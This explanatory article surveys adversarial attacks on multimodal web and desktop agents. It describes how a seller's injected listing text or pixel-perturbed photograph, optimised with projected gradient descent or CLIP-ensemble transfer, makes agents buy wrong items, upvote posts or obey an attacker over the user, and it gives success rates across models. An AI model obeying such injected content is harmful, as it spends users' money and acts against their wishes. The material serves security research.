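# Adversarial robustness of multimodal web and desktop agents

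## What is a multimodal web or desktop agent, and how can it be attacked?

A multimodal agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites or in desktop software by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. It is built around a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Ordinary software called the scaffold prepares the model's input, interprets its output and performs the resulting clicks and keystrokes. A computer-use agent is a multimodal agent that operates a whole desktop, not only a browser. Commercial examples of multimodal agents include Anthropic's Claude computer use, Google's Gemini computer use, and "AI browsers" such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet.

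A multimodal web or desktop agent can spend its user's money and write in its user's name, so other people have a reason to interfere with it. Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep working correctly when someone manipulates its inputs to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in image classifiers and later in chat models. An agent takes in images like a classifier and follows written instructions like a chat model, so it is exposed to both kinds of attack. Unlike those systems, it can also act on its mistakes by buying things, sending messages and changing files.

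### One purchase, step by step

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with requests such as buying the cheapest red blanket in the "Blankets & Throws" category of an online shop. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work on such a request into four stages, which repeat until the task ends.

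The scaffold first builds an observation, which is everything the model will receive about the current page. It takes a screenshot and usually also extracts the accessibility tree, a structured text list of the page's elements that browsers provide for screen readers and similar aids. A blanket might appear there as a link with an identifier, a name and a price. Some scaffolds add a set-of-marks, in which a script draws a numbered box around every clickable element in the screenshot. Some also add captions. In the agents of Koh and colleagues, a smaller model called the captioner described every image on the page, and the scaffold wrote each description into the accessibility tree. The photograph of a blanket therefore reached the main model both as pixels in the screenshot and as a phrase in the text, and an attacker could target either one.

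Next, the scaffold sends the observation, the user's request and a record of earlier steps to the policy model, which proposes actions. Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026), in *WebChallenger*, write this standard design as $a_t = \pi(o_t, h_t)$, where one call to the model $\pi$ at step $t$ turns the observation $o_t$ and the history $h_t$ into the next action $a_t$. The model replies in free text, which might explain that blanket 21 is red and costs the least, and recommend clicking 21.

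The scaffold then searches the reply for a command, for instance by matching it against a fixed text pattern. It keeps the command to click on 21 and discards the explanation.

Finally, the scaffold looks up which element is numbered 21 and makes the browser click it. The number is valid only for this rendering of the page. If the shop later reorders its results, 21 may belong to another blanket, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer the agent to one particular product. After the click, a new page loads and the scaffold observes it. The loop repeats through the product page, the basket and the checkout until the model issues a stop command.

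Agents differ most in how they identify the thing they want to click. Researchers use the term "grounding" for matching an intended action to a place on the screen. Koh and colleagues let the model answer with an element's number because many models at the time weren't trained to give exact coordinates. Newer systems often do give coordinates. *WebFovea* (2026) sorts current web agents into two families. The first includes Claude computer use, Gemini computer use and the open model UI-TARS. The second includes Browser Use, Agent-E and SeeAct, which work from the structure of the page. The older formats are still in use. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests current models with the accessibility tree alone and with the tree plus a screenshot.

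Captioners became common because they improved agents' success rates. On the tasks of Koh and colleagues, GPT-4 succeeded 7.25% of the time with the accessibility tree alone and 12.75% with captions added. GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, reached 15.05% with the screenshot added and 16.37% with a set-of-marks in place of the tree. Hwang and colleagues still used a separate small vision model for captions in 2026.

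### The environments behind most of the attack studies

The blanket request comes from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on three websites that researchers run on their own servers: a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, a discussion forum with 31,464 image-rich posts, and a shop with product pages from Amazon. Every task requires some understanding of images. Koh and colleagues wrote scoring functions that inspect the result. For the blanket, the function opens the latest order and checks that it contains the right product number and the word "Red". Private copies of websites also suit research on attacks, because a researcher can plant a malicious listing, watch what the agent does with it, and reset the site afterwards, all without harming real shoppers.

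*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests desktop agents in virtual machines, simulated computers that software can restore to a saved state. Its 369 tasks involve programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail client and the LibreOffice suite. The agent receives a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both, and responds with short pieces of code that move the mouse, click at given coordinates or press keys. Three special actions let it wait, declare the task impossible or declare it done. The loop ends when the agent makes either declaration or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

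Scores on both benchmarks have risen sharply since 2024. On VisualWebArena, the best agent in 2024 completed 16.4% of tasks, compared with 88.7% for people. Hwang and colleagues list 52.9% for an agent built on GPT-5. On OSWorld, the best agent in 2024 completed 12.24% of tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports 83.4% for Claude Opus 5, which is above the original human figure.

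Harder benchmarks have followed. A typical task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent in the original evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 72.6% for that newer model on the same benchmark, but this figure comes from a latency simulation and is not directly comparable with the others. On the web, the leading agents in *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reach 62.3%.

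These dates matter because attack results from early 2024 come from tests on a kind of agent that failed about five in six ordinary VisualWebArena tasks. Later agents read pages far better, which could make them harder to fool or more capable of carrying out what an attacker wants.

### Small changes to pixels

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to alter how a model interprets it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the effect using a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker can raise the total by shifting every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the total grows by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect can be large when there are many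 values, even though none moves by more than $\epsilon$. A thumbnail of 256 by 256 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each, has 196,608 values. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because its shifts cancel out on average.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same kind of attack to work. They changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph by shifting pixel values by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

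Researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change an image with an L-infinity bound, which *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) defines as the maximum deviation of a pixel value across all colour channels. Every pixel may change, but no colour value may change by more than the cap. A common cap in work on agents is 16/256. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may move each value up or down by 16 levels, about 6% of the range. A blanket pixel with a red value of 200 can end up anywhere from 184 to 216, and its green and blue values can move just as far. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, take this cap from a convention in earlier research about what people fail to notice. It is still about sixteen times the shift in the GoogLeNet example, and a careful viewer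 might see some grain on a plain background.

Most researchers use projected gradient descent to find the best change within the cap. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established this method as a benchmark for attacks.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the cap.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells for each colour value whether raising it slightly would help or hurt the attacker's aim.
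3. Move every value one small step in the direction that helps.
4. Return any value that has crossed the cap to the edge of the permitted range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from the second step until the attack stops improving.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $\alpha$ the step size, $L$ the model's error on the correct answer $y$, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\Pi$ the projection. With steps of two levels, the red value of 200 could climb to 216 in eight rounds and then stay there. This version pushes the model away from the correct answer. An attacker who wants one specific wrong answer puts that answer in place of $y$ and reverses the sign, so that the error on it falls.

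*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that penalising large changes, instead of capping and projecting them, works badly because the penalty acts only on the largest change. It ignores another that is almost as large, so the search swings back and forth between the two.

Mądry and colleagues restarted their method from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final errors clustered tightly. This led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that a rare, much stronger perturbation might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes their method as the standard benchmark attack.

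A vision-language model produces text and has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker's aim changes slightly. Wu and colleagues choose a target text $z$ and search for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model most likely to write it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \log \pi(z \mid x + \delta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the component of the agent that the attacker targets, and $x$ is the original image. An attacker who targets the captioner can make it describe a grey blanket in a photograph as red, or produce a caption that contains an instruction.

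Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, which a white-box attacker has and a black-box attacker lacks. A black-box attacker can send inputs and study the replies, or build the image on a different model and rely on transfer, meaning that the image also works on the target. White-box access gives the stronger test. A network that Mądry and colleagues hardened against attack classified 46% of small photographs correctly under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under black-box transfer attacks.

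An attacker may have different access to each component of an agent. The policy model may be a closed commercial product while the captioner is a small model whose parameters anyone can download. Wu and colleagues point out that input processors like the captioner often run on the user's own machine, which makes an open model the likely choice. An attacker may then have exact gradients for the captioner but not for the rest of the agent.

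### Who attacks, and through what

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who uses clever wording or a specially prepared image in their message to get the model to do something it was trained to refuse. In a typical jailbreak study, the attacker controls nearly the whole input.

In a prompt injection attack, a third party places instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a product description or a forum post, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. The user is honest and probably never sees the text. The injected request may be an ordinary one that a model would not normally refuse, such as putting a particular blanket in a basket. Attacks with fake interface elements are similar. Han and colleagues describe attacks that use pop-up overlays, online advertisements and extra elements beside genuine form fields. These attacks depend on the agent trusting an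 instruction or a cue on the page.

A perturbation works through pixel values and needs no readable message. Either sort of attacker can use one. A user can perturb an image to jailbreak a chat model, and a seller can perturb a product photograph to mislead somebody else's agent. The categories also overlap inside an agent. When a perturbed photograph makes the captioner write an instruction, the policy model receives it as injected text. For the seller, the image has the advantage of what Wu and colleagues call plausible deniability. A shop's moderators can read a suspicious description, but a perturbed photograph just looks slightly grainy.

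### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what an attacker can see and change. In Wu and colleagues' threat model, the user is honest and the attacker is another legitimate user of the same site, either the seller of one product or the author of one post. Attackers cannot change the user's request, the agent's prompts, its model parameters, other people's listings or the site's design. They may add one piece of text to their own listing or perturb one of their own images within the 16/256 cap. This leaves roughly 95% of the pixels in the agent's screenshot unchanged.

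Han and colleagues separate preparation from the attack. They assume that during preparation the attacker has full access to the agent's code and to an open model that the agent runs on. Once the image is online, the attacker can only wait, and does not know the exact request, which products will appear beside theirs, where on the page their image will land, or which number the scaffold will give it. An advertiser is in much the same position, controlling one space on the page but not the rest.

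Other research assumes a far stronger attacker. Han and colleagues cite WebInject, an attack that assumes white-box access to the model and control of the entire rendered page, so the perturbation can cover everything the agent sees. An attacker who adds fake elements beside a genuine form also needs some way to change the page's code. These assumptions fit an attacker who owns the website or has broken into it, but not a marketplace seller, so a high success rate under them is little evidence of what one listing can do on an otherwise uncompromised site.

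### Counting successes

Two measures recur throughout this research. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent reaches the attacker's goal, as each study defines it. The benign success rate is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Both are needed to judge an agent, because one that always stops at the first page has an attack success rate of zero but also completes no user tasks.

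The two rates come from different runs, so they need not add up to 100%. An attacked agent may also do something that neither the user nor the attacker wants, such as buying a towel instead of the cheapest red blanket or the attacker's blanket.

Studies also differ in what they count as reaching the attacker's goal. Wu and colleagues check the state of the website at the end of the run and, where the goal requires it, the agent's answer. Han and colleagues count the action that the browser executes. A study that counts a changed caption or model reply measures an earlier step in the loop, and the scaffold may still fail to turn that reply into the click the attacker wanted. Wu and colleagues start each run on the page that holds the malicious text or image, because a run in which the agent never meets the attack can't measure its robustness. A rate of 30% in such a test means 30% of the runs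 in which the agent has already arrived at the attacker's page. The share of all shopping trips that go wrong would be lower, by an amount that depends on how often agents open that page.

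## Can one product listing take over a web agent?

One listing was often enough to take over the web agents of 2024. Wu and colleagues altered a single image on a page, and an agent built on GPT-4V then carried out the attacker's goal in 67% of runs. Their study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and researchers still compare newer attacks with it. The test conditions favoured the attacker. Every run began on the page with the altered image, the researchers had picked tasks that GPT-4V could already do, and the agent relied on a small open model to describe images. The rate fell to 31% when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4V.

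### Building the test

The test set, VisualWebArena-Adv (VWA-Adv), contains 200 tasks on the three VisualWebArena sites. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, the first version of the same study, Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) started with requests that GPT-4V with a captioner, the best agent at the time, had completed. An agent that can't find the checkout won't buy an attacker's product either, so including tasks beyond its ability would have made it look safer than it was. On the tasks they kept, the agent succeeded in 82% of runs without an attack. The figure is below 100% because the commercial model's replies varied between runs, even at the setting meant to make them repeatable.

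For each request, the researchers drew the attacker's image at random from the images the agent had seen while doing the task. They then wrote the attacker's goal using a list of 25 templates. Fifteen of these aim to give the agent a false belief about an item, such as its colour, price, number of reviews or seller's email address. Wu and colleagues call this "illusioning". Suppose a user asks for the planter with the most plants, and a seller makes a pot with one plant look like a pot with five. The agent still tries to do what the user asked, but buys the wrong pot.

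The other ten templates change what the agent is trying to do, which the researchers call "goal misdirection". The agent might upvote a post without the user asking it to, or offer a seller more money when the user wanted to offer less. In every task, the attacker's goal and the user's goal have different success criteria.

None of these goals specifies a particular click, because the listing's number changes from page to page. The attack has to give the agent a belief or an intention and let it work out the clicks. When the agent stops, a script checks whether the attacker got the intended result by examining the shopping cart, the current page's URL, the text the agent submitted or its final answer, depending on the task.

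### Writing the attack into the listing

In the simplest attack, the seller types a false claim or an instruction into the listing's text. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which reuses these texts to test injection detectors, prints two examples. One gives a false price, and the other calls a product unavailable so that the agent will avoid it.

This attack succeeded in 40% of runs in the study by Wu and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the policy model. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) found the same average in *AgentVigil* when they reran the original texts against GPT-4o, with 36% success on one half of the text tasks and 44% on the other.

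### Writing the attack into the photograph

The captioner attack gets the seller's words into the policy model's text input through a picture. The attacker chooses a caption $z$ and searches, within the 16/256 cap, for the perturbation $\delta$ of the photograph $x$ that makes the captioner $\pi_{\text{cap}}$ most likely to write it. A captioner writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the quantity to maximise is a sum with one term for each token:

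$$\log \pi_{\text{cap}}(z \mid x+\delta) = \sum_j \log \pi_{\text{cap}}(z_j \mid z_{<j},\, x+\delta)$$

Each term measures how likely the captioner is to write the next token of the attacker's caption, given the altered photograph and the tokens before it. A single very unlikely token greatly lowers the sum, so the perturbation has to work for the entire caption. Wu and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from the unaltered photograph, saved images along the way, and kept the one whose caption needed the fewest edits to match the target.

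The target captions don't have to read like captions. Some were false descriptions of the image, such as a different vehicle from the one pictured, and others were orders to the agent. The captioner exactly reproduced eleven of the twelve sample targets that Wu and colleagues print, including one of about a hundred words that tells the agent to upvote a post before continuing with the user's request.

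An attacker who controls the caption does not always control the agent. In the tests with GPT-4o, the attack corrupted 92% of the captions, but only 31% of runs achieved the attacker's goal. The attacker lost 8 points at the captioner and another 61 after the caption had been corrupted. Some of that second loss must come from ordinary errors, since GPT-4o with a captioner also failed about a quarter of the user's tasks without an attack.

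The image attack's 31% success rate is strong compared with the text attack's 40%. Text typed into the listing always reaches the policy model, while a seller who can only alter the photograph gets the words through 92% of the time. About a third of those runs succeed. The captioner in effect lets the seller insert text through the photograph. This is possible because the captioner's weights are public, and the seller doesn't need GPT-4o's weights, which are secret.

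The attack still depends on the policy model accepting the false caption. When Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4V the altered photographs directly, it described 95% of them accurately and never produced the attacker's caption. But inside the agent, where it received both the screenshot and the false caption, it followed the caption. When the researchers had GPT-4V write the captions itself, the captioner attack's success rate on the false-belief tasks fell from 75% to 5%, while GPT-4V's success rate on the user's tasks fell only from 82% to 77%.

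Most of the pages in the test held more than ten images, and asking a commercial model to describe each one takes time and money. Using a small open model as a separate captioner is cheaper.

### Four policy models compared

The first version of the study reports results separately for the two kinds of attacker goal. All four agents in the table used the same captioner, the open model LLaVA, and faced the captioner attack.

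| Policy model | Attacker's goal: false belief | Attacker's goal: changed action | User's task, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 74% |

For three of the models, the false-belief attack worked almost as often as the agent completed ordinary tasks. This makes sense because an agent that is wrong about a blanket's colour still has to find and click the button that adds it to the cart, so the attacker depends on the agent's competence as much as the user does. The attack succeeded less often against Claude 3 Opus than against GPT-4V (58% against 75%, first column), but Claude also completed fewer of the user's tasks. Dividing the attack rate by the ordinary success rate gives about 0.95 for Claude and 0.91 for GPT-4V, which suggests Claude was no harder to fool, though this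 measure is crude because the two rates come from different runs.

Wu and colleagues called it a worrying trend that changes which improve an agent's ordinary performance also help the attacker. Their clearest example is the captioner, which raised GPT-4V's success on the user's tasks from 60% to 82% and is also the component that the attack exploits.

GPT-4o doesn't fit the trend. It was second best at the user's tasks and the hardest of the four to attack, with a ratio of about 0.65 on false beliefs. Wu and colleagues suggest that its very low rate on changed actions may come from the "instruction hierarchy", a training method that teaches a model to rank instructions by source and give the lowest priority to those in outside content. The table is consistent with this. The success of changed-action attacks was about four fifths lower against GPT-4o than against GPT-4V, but that of false-belief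 attacks was only about a third lower. A caption that describes a grey blanket as red contains no instruction, so training a model to disregard instructions in outside content wouldn't obviously help it reject the caption.

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and later tests of text attacks suggest the opposite for the most capable models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often six models completed user tasks and how often they followed injected instructions. GPT-5 completed the most user tasks, 89%, and followed the fewest injections, 13%. DeepSeek-R1 completed 67% and followed 43%. Llama 4 Maverick followed only 17%, but it also completed just 22% of user tasks, and a model that weak may fail at the attacker's tasks for the same reasons it fails at the user's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*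 (2026), which reports on a large public competition, compared attack rates with scores on a hard science exam and found that a model's family and training mattered more than its raw capability. More capable agents can do more for an attacker, but some developers have evidently trained theirs to resist.

### How much does the test resemble a real shop?

Every run started on the attacker's page, so the 67% success rate overstates the risk per shopping trip. Wu and colleagues did not try to measure by how much. Summaries tend to omit this starting condition. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, gives 67% as the success rate against visual web agents without mentioning the starting page or the captioner.

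The same photograph can also work on shoppers who make different requests, so a seller doesn't have to guess a shopper's exact words. Wu and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded and ran them again from the same page with a different user request. The attacks worked again in 87% of cases with GPT-4V, 82% with Claude 3 Opus and 67% with each of the other two models. These rates cover only photographs that had already worked once.

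GPT-4V with a captioner had solved every original request, so the task set suits its strengths and probably inflates both its ordinary success rate and its attack rate relative to the other models. This bias can hardly explain the whole gap between GPT-4V and GPT-4o, since GPT-4o completed 74% of the same tasks but reached the attacker's goal less than half as often as GPT-4V.

One advantage of the selection is that Wu and colleagues knew an agent had completed each request they started from. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticises VisualWebArena for generating tasks from templates without automatically checking that they are feasible. It accepts the three sites as faithful working copies of real platforms. But a real shop's pages keep changing, while the review notes that VisualWebArena's tasks only swap details within a fixed interface and set of data.

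For agents in use now, the most important condition is that the attack requires a captioner. Many current agents send the screenshot straight to the policy model, so they have no captioner to target. Even when an agent has one, the attacker must know which model it is. Wu and colleagues built their images using the same captioner as the agent, and the drop to 5% when GPT-4V wrote its own captions shows that those images transfer poorly to a different model.

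Some new agents still have this weak point. In their 2026 VisualWebArena tests, Hwang and colleagues used GLM-4-32B, a text-only language model, to make decisions and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, to caption images. The policy model in the 2024 agents could have compared the caption with the screenshot, but a text-only model can't, so the newer design may be easier to mislead through captions.

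The study could also understate the danger. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as well-engineered versions of existing methods and regard the success rates as a lower bound. An attacker who keeps trying new wordings against a particular model may succeed more often than the study's attacks did.

### Has anyone repeated it on newer models?

Nobody appears to have rerun the full benchmark on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have repeated parts of it.

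Wang and colleagues came closest with the text attack. They also searched for stronger wordings using a method that needs no access to the model's parameters. In each round, a helper model rewrote the attack texts, the researchers tested the results on an agent running GPT-4o, and the texts that worked became the starting point for the next round. After ten rounds, they tested the five best texts on 100 tasks that they had not used in the search.

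| Policy model | Original texts | Texts optimised against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |
| Gemini 2 Flash (experimental) | 50% | 67% |

The search made the attack more successful against three of the models but less successful against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed the plain original texts more often than the elaborate new ones. A model's attack rate therefore depends a good deal on whether the attacker prepared for that model. All four models date from 2024. Wang and colleagues used a 2025 model, o3-mini, elsewhere in their work, but its early version could not fully run the VWA-Adv software.

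Han and colleagues repeated the captioner attack in 2026 on 540 of their own tasks in the VisualWebArena shop. They counted a success only when the browser clicked the attacker's item and the agent would otherwise have chosen a different one. The attack succeeded 8.9% of the time when the agent read the accessibility tree and 9.3% with a set-of-marks. These rates are far below 31%, but the policy model was CogVLM, an open model from 2023, and the attack had to produce one specific click, whereas Wu and colleagues had accepted a range of outcomes. The result is a reason not to assume that the 2024 rates apply to other agents, and it provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

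Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, kept the VisualWebArena agent software but replaced the websites and the attacks. Across eight agents, attacks that did not adapt succeeded in 15.2% of runs, and attacks that learned from earlier runs succeeded in 20.4%. Like Wu and colleagues, they judged success by the state of the website. But their averages include attacks that add text to the user's request, which no seller can do. *ShieldAgent* (2025) reuses the VWA-Adv tasks to test whether a separate monitor can recognise a run that has gone wrong.

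The original texts would probably do much worse today than they did in 2024. *AgentDyn* (2026) tried three standard injection templates on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded success rates between 0% and 5%. But those agents worked through software tools and did not view web pages, and the templates were instructions, the kind of attack that GPT-4o already resisted best in 2024. Captions that only misdescribe a product succeeded against GPT-4o in almost half of runs, and they have not been tested on a leading 2026 model.

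## Do image attacks built on open models work on closed ones?

Image attacks built on open models often work on closed ones when the attacker only needs the model to see something that isn't in the picture. In 2026, researchers used public image models to alter photographs in ways that misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, though at very different rates. Attacks that require the model to obey an instruction or write an exact command have rarely worked on a model of a different design.

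Whether attacks transfer from open models to closed ones matters most for agents without a captioner, because the attacker has to mislead the policy model itself. That model is usually a closed commercial product, so the attacker must develop the attack on public models and rely on it transferring.

### Moving an image's embedding

The black-box attack of Wu and colleagues uses CLIP, a family of public models that match pictures with captions. Each CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which both turn their input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training brings a picture's embedding close to the embedding of a caption that fits it. Cosine similarity, which measures this closeness, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

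The attacker chooses a target text $z$ and a negative text $z^-$, which describes what the model should stop seeing. One of the pairs that Wu and colleagues used was "a white cellphone" and "a black cellphone". The attacker then searches, within the 16/256 cap, for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \Big( \cos\big(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta),\, E_y^{(i)}(z)\big) - \cos\big(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta),\, E_y^{(i)}(z^-)\big) \Big)$$

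Here $i$ numbers the four CLIP models, and $E_x^{(i)}$ and $E_y^{(i)}$ are the image and text encoders of model $i$. Suppose one model gives a photograph of a grey blanket a similarity of 0.22 to "a red blanket" and 0.28 to "a grey blanket". The bracket for that model is then −0.06. If the perturbation changes the two similarities to 0.35 and 0.15, the bracket rises to 0.20, and the model now matches the image more closely to "a red blanket".

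The formula doesn't include the closed model, so the attacker assumes that a model trained to describe similar pictures responds to much the same features as CLIP does. The attack often worked on GPT-4V, which wrote a caption equivalent to the target text for 71% of the altered images.

Wu and colleagues then tested the attack with parts removed. Without the negative text, the rate fell to 46%. With one encoder instead of four, it fell to between 9% and 31%, depending on the encoder. A perturbation built on one encoder can exploit quirks that no other model shares, but it has fewer such quirks to exploit if it must work on all four.

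The attack's success also depended on the size at which the researchers optimised the image, and 180 pixels worked best. A square image of that size has 97,200 colour values to adjust, compared with 338,688 at 336 pixels, the input size of the largest encoder in the set. Wu and colleagues think having more values to adjust lets the search overfit to CLIP. The size at which GPT-4V later received the image made little difference, so a shop that rescales its sellers' photographs wouldn't necessarily undo the attack.

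Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, deal with the same overfitting more directly. Before each step of the search, they split the gradient into patterns ranging from broad patches of colour to fine grain, and multiply each pattern by $(1-d)^p$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the broadest pattern to 1 for the finest and $p$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. This leaves the broad patterns almost intact and largely removes the finest ones, which they regard as specific to the encoders used for the search. A separate term matches the altered picture to the target region by region.

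They tested the method on 15 models with 1,000 pairs of pictures and a cap of 16/255. Its success rate was higher than the best earlier method's by 12.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with smaller gains on OpenAI's and Google's models, so attacks of this kind are still improving. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o judged the model's captions for the altered picture and the target picture similar enough. Like the 71% for GPT-4V, the success rate measures only what a model writes about a picture shown on its own.

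### The same picture on a full page

A web agent usually sees a product photograph as one small part of a screenshot. Wu and colleagues tried the CLIP attack on two agents that used GPT-4o as the policy model. The first worked from the screenshot and the page's text, without captions, and the attack succeeded in 10% of runs. The second had GPT-4o caption each image separately before choosing an action. The attack corrupted 38% of those captions and succeeded in 19% of runs.

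The perturbation is more likely to work in captioning because the model processes each picture alone, whereas the altered picture takes up less than 5% of the pixels in the screenshot.

If every success came through a corrupted caption, about half of the captions corrupted by the CLIP attack led to the attacker's goal, compared with about a third for the attack on the open captioner. One possible reason is that many of the captioner attack's texts were orders, which GPT-4o tends to disregard, while all thirteen target texts that Wu and colleagues print for the CLIP attack are plain descriptions. The altered picture also appears in the screenshot, where it may reinforce the false caption.

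The researchers built an artificial test to find out why the effect shrinks on a full page. They placed four pictures, one of them altered, on a blank background and asked the model to select the first picture that matched the attacker's description. They varied the sizes of the pictures and the screenshot, and ran the test with and without text describing the original picture.

| Picture and screenshot size (pixels) | Picture's share of the width | No competing text | With competing text |
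|---|---|---|---|
| 256 in 512 | 1/2 | 55% | 38% |
| 128 in 512 | 1/4 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 2048 | 1/8 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 2048 | 1/16 | 29% | 13% |

Without competing text, success falls steadily as the picture takes up less of the screenshot. Adding text lowers success in every row, by half or more for 128-pixel pictures and by less than a third for 256-pixel ones. With text present, a 256-pixel picture in a large screenshot succeeds more often than a 128-pixel picture in a small one, although it fills less of the screenshot. This suggests that the picture's absolute size matters as well as its share of the screenshot, but the table's eight rates are weak evidence for that.

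A real shopping page combines small pictures with plenty of text, which is the worst case for the attacker. The screenshot-only agent also had to complete a task after misreading the picture, so its 10% is unsurprisingly lower than anything in the table. Wu and colleagues suggest that phone apps could be more vulnerable.

### Results on the models of 2026

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested how well this approach works against newer commercial models, deliberately using only existing methods. They ran projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps on a set of public CLIP encoders, making small random changes to the picture during the process so that the result wouldn't depend on exact pixel positions. The target could be a text or another picture. They usually capped pixel changes at 8/255, half of what Wu and colleagues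 allowed. The commercial models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, which all came out in February or March 2026 and have since been followed by newer models.

The title refers to the trust that users place in a model's answers. If an attacker makes a chatbot see a different picture from the one the user sees, the chatbot's honest answer can mislead the user, who trusts it because it came from the chatbot. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the model hasn't broken any rule.

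In one test, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the 1945 surrender of Japan, and moved each towards the text "fake news". They asked six models five times whether each photograph was authentic. In another test, they altered portraits of ten public figures to make each resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. They left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of this test because both decline to identify people in images.

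| Model | Historical photograph judged fake | Person identified as the attacker's choice | Person not identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini (3 Pro Image Preview for the photographs, 3.1 Pro for the people) | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

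The results for the historical photographs are striking but hard to interpret. Every picture in the test had been altered, so a model that notices the grain might call a picture fake for that reason. Zhang and colleagues found elsewhere that models shown an original and an altered picture side by side could identify the altered one. A fairer comparison would include the same photographs with an equally strong perturbation aimed at unrelated text.

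The identity test avoids this problem, because grain alone doesn't make a model mistake one person for a particular other person. Hiding an identity was also much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to name the right person in 84% of cases but named the attacker's choice in only 22%. The attack succeeded more often when both people were of the same gender, but ten people are too few to say much about that.

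These rates depend heavily on the cap. At 4/255, the attack almost never produced the attacker's chosen identity on any model, while at 16/255 the rates were much higher than at the 8/255 used in the table. Most of the benefit of a longer search came in the first 10,000 steps. After that, the attack became slightly less effective against Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because the perturbation had begun to overfit to the public encoders.

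### Making a cheap watch look expensive

The shopping examples are closer to what a web agent does. Zhang and colleagues showed the models a $440 Casio G-Shock beside a $50 entry-level watch and asked which one to buy. Every model recommended the Casio. The researchers then altered the picture of the cheaper watch to resemble a Rolex Submariner, which costs about $10,000, and every model switched to the cheaper watch.

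Lowering a competitor's appeal took an even smaller change. All six models recommended an Apple smartwatch over a Samsung one, but most changed their recommendation after a perturbation of at most 4/255 moved the Apple Watch image towards a toy watch made of candy. The same limit had almost no effect in the identity test, where the attacker needed the models to give one particular name. Here the attacker only needed the Apple Watch to look worse than the Samsung.

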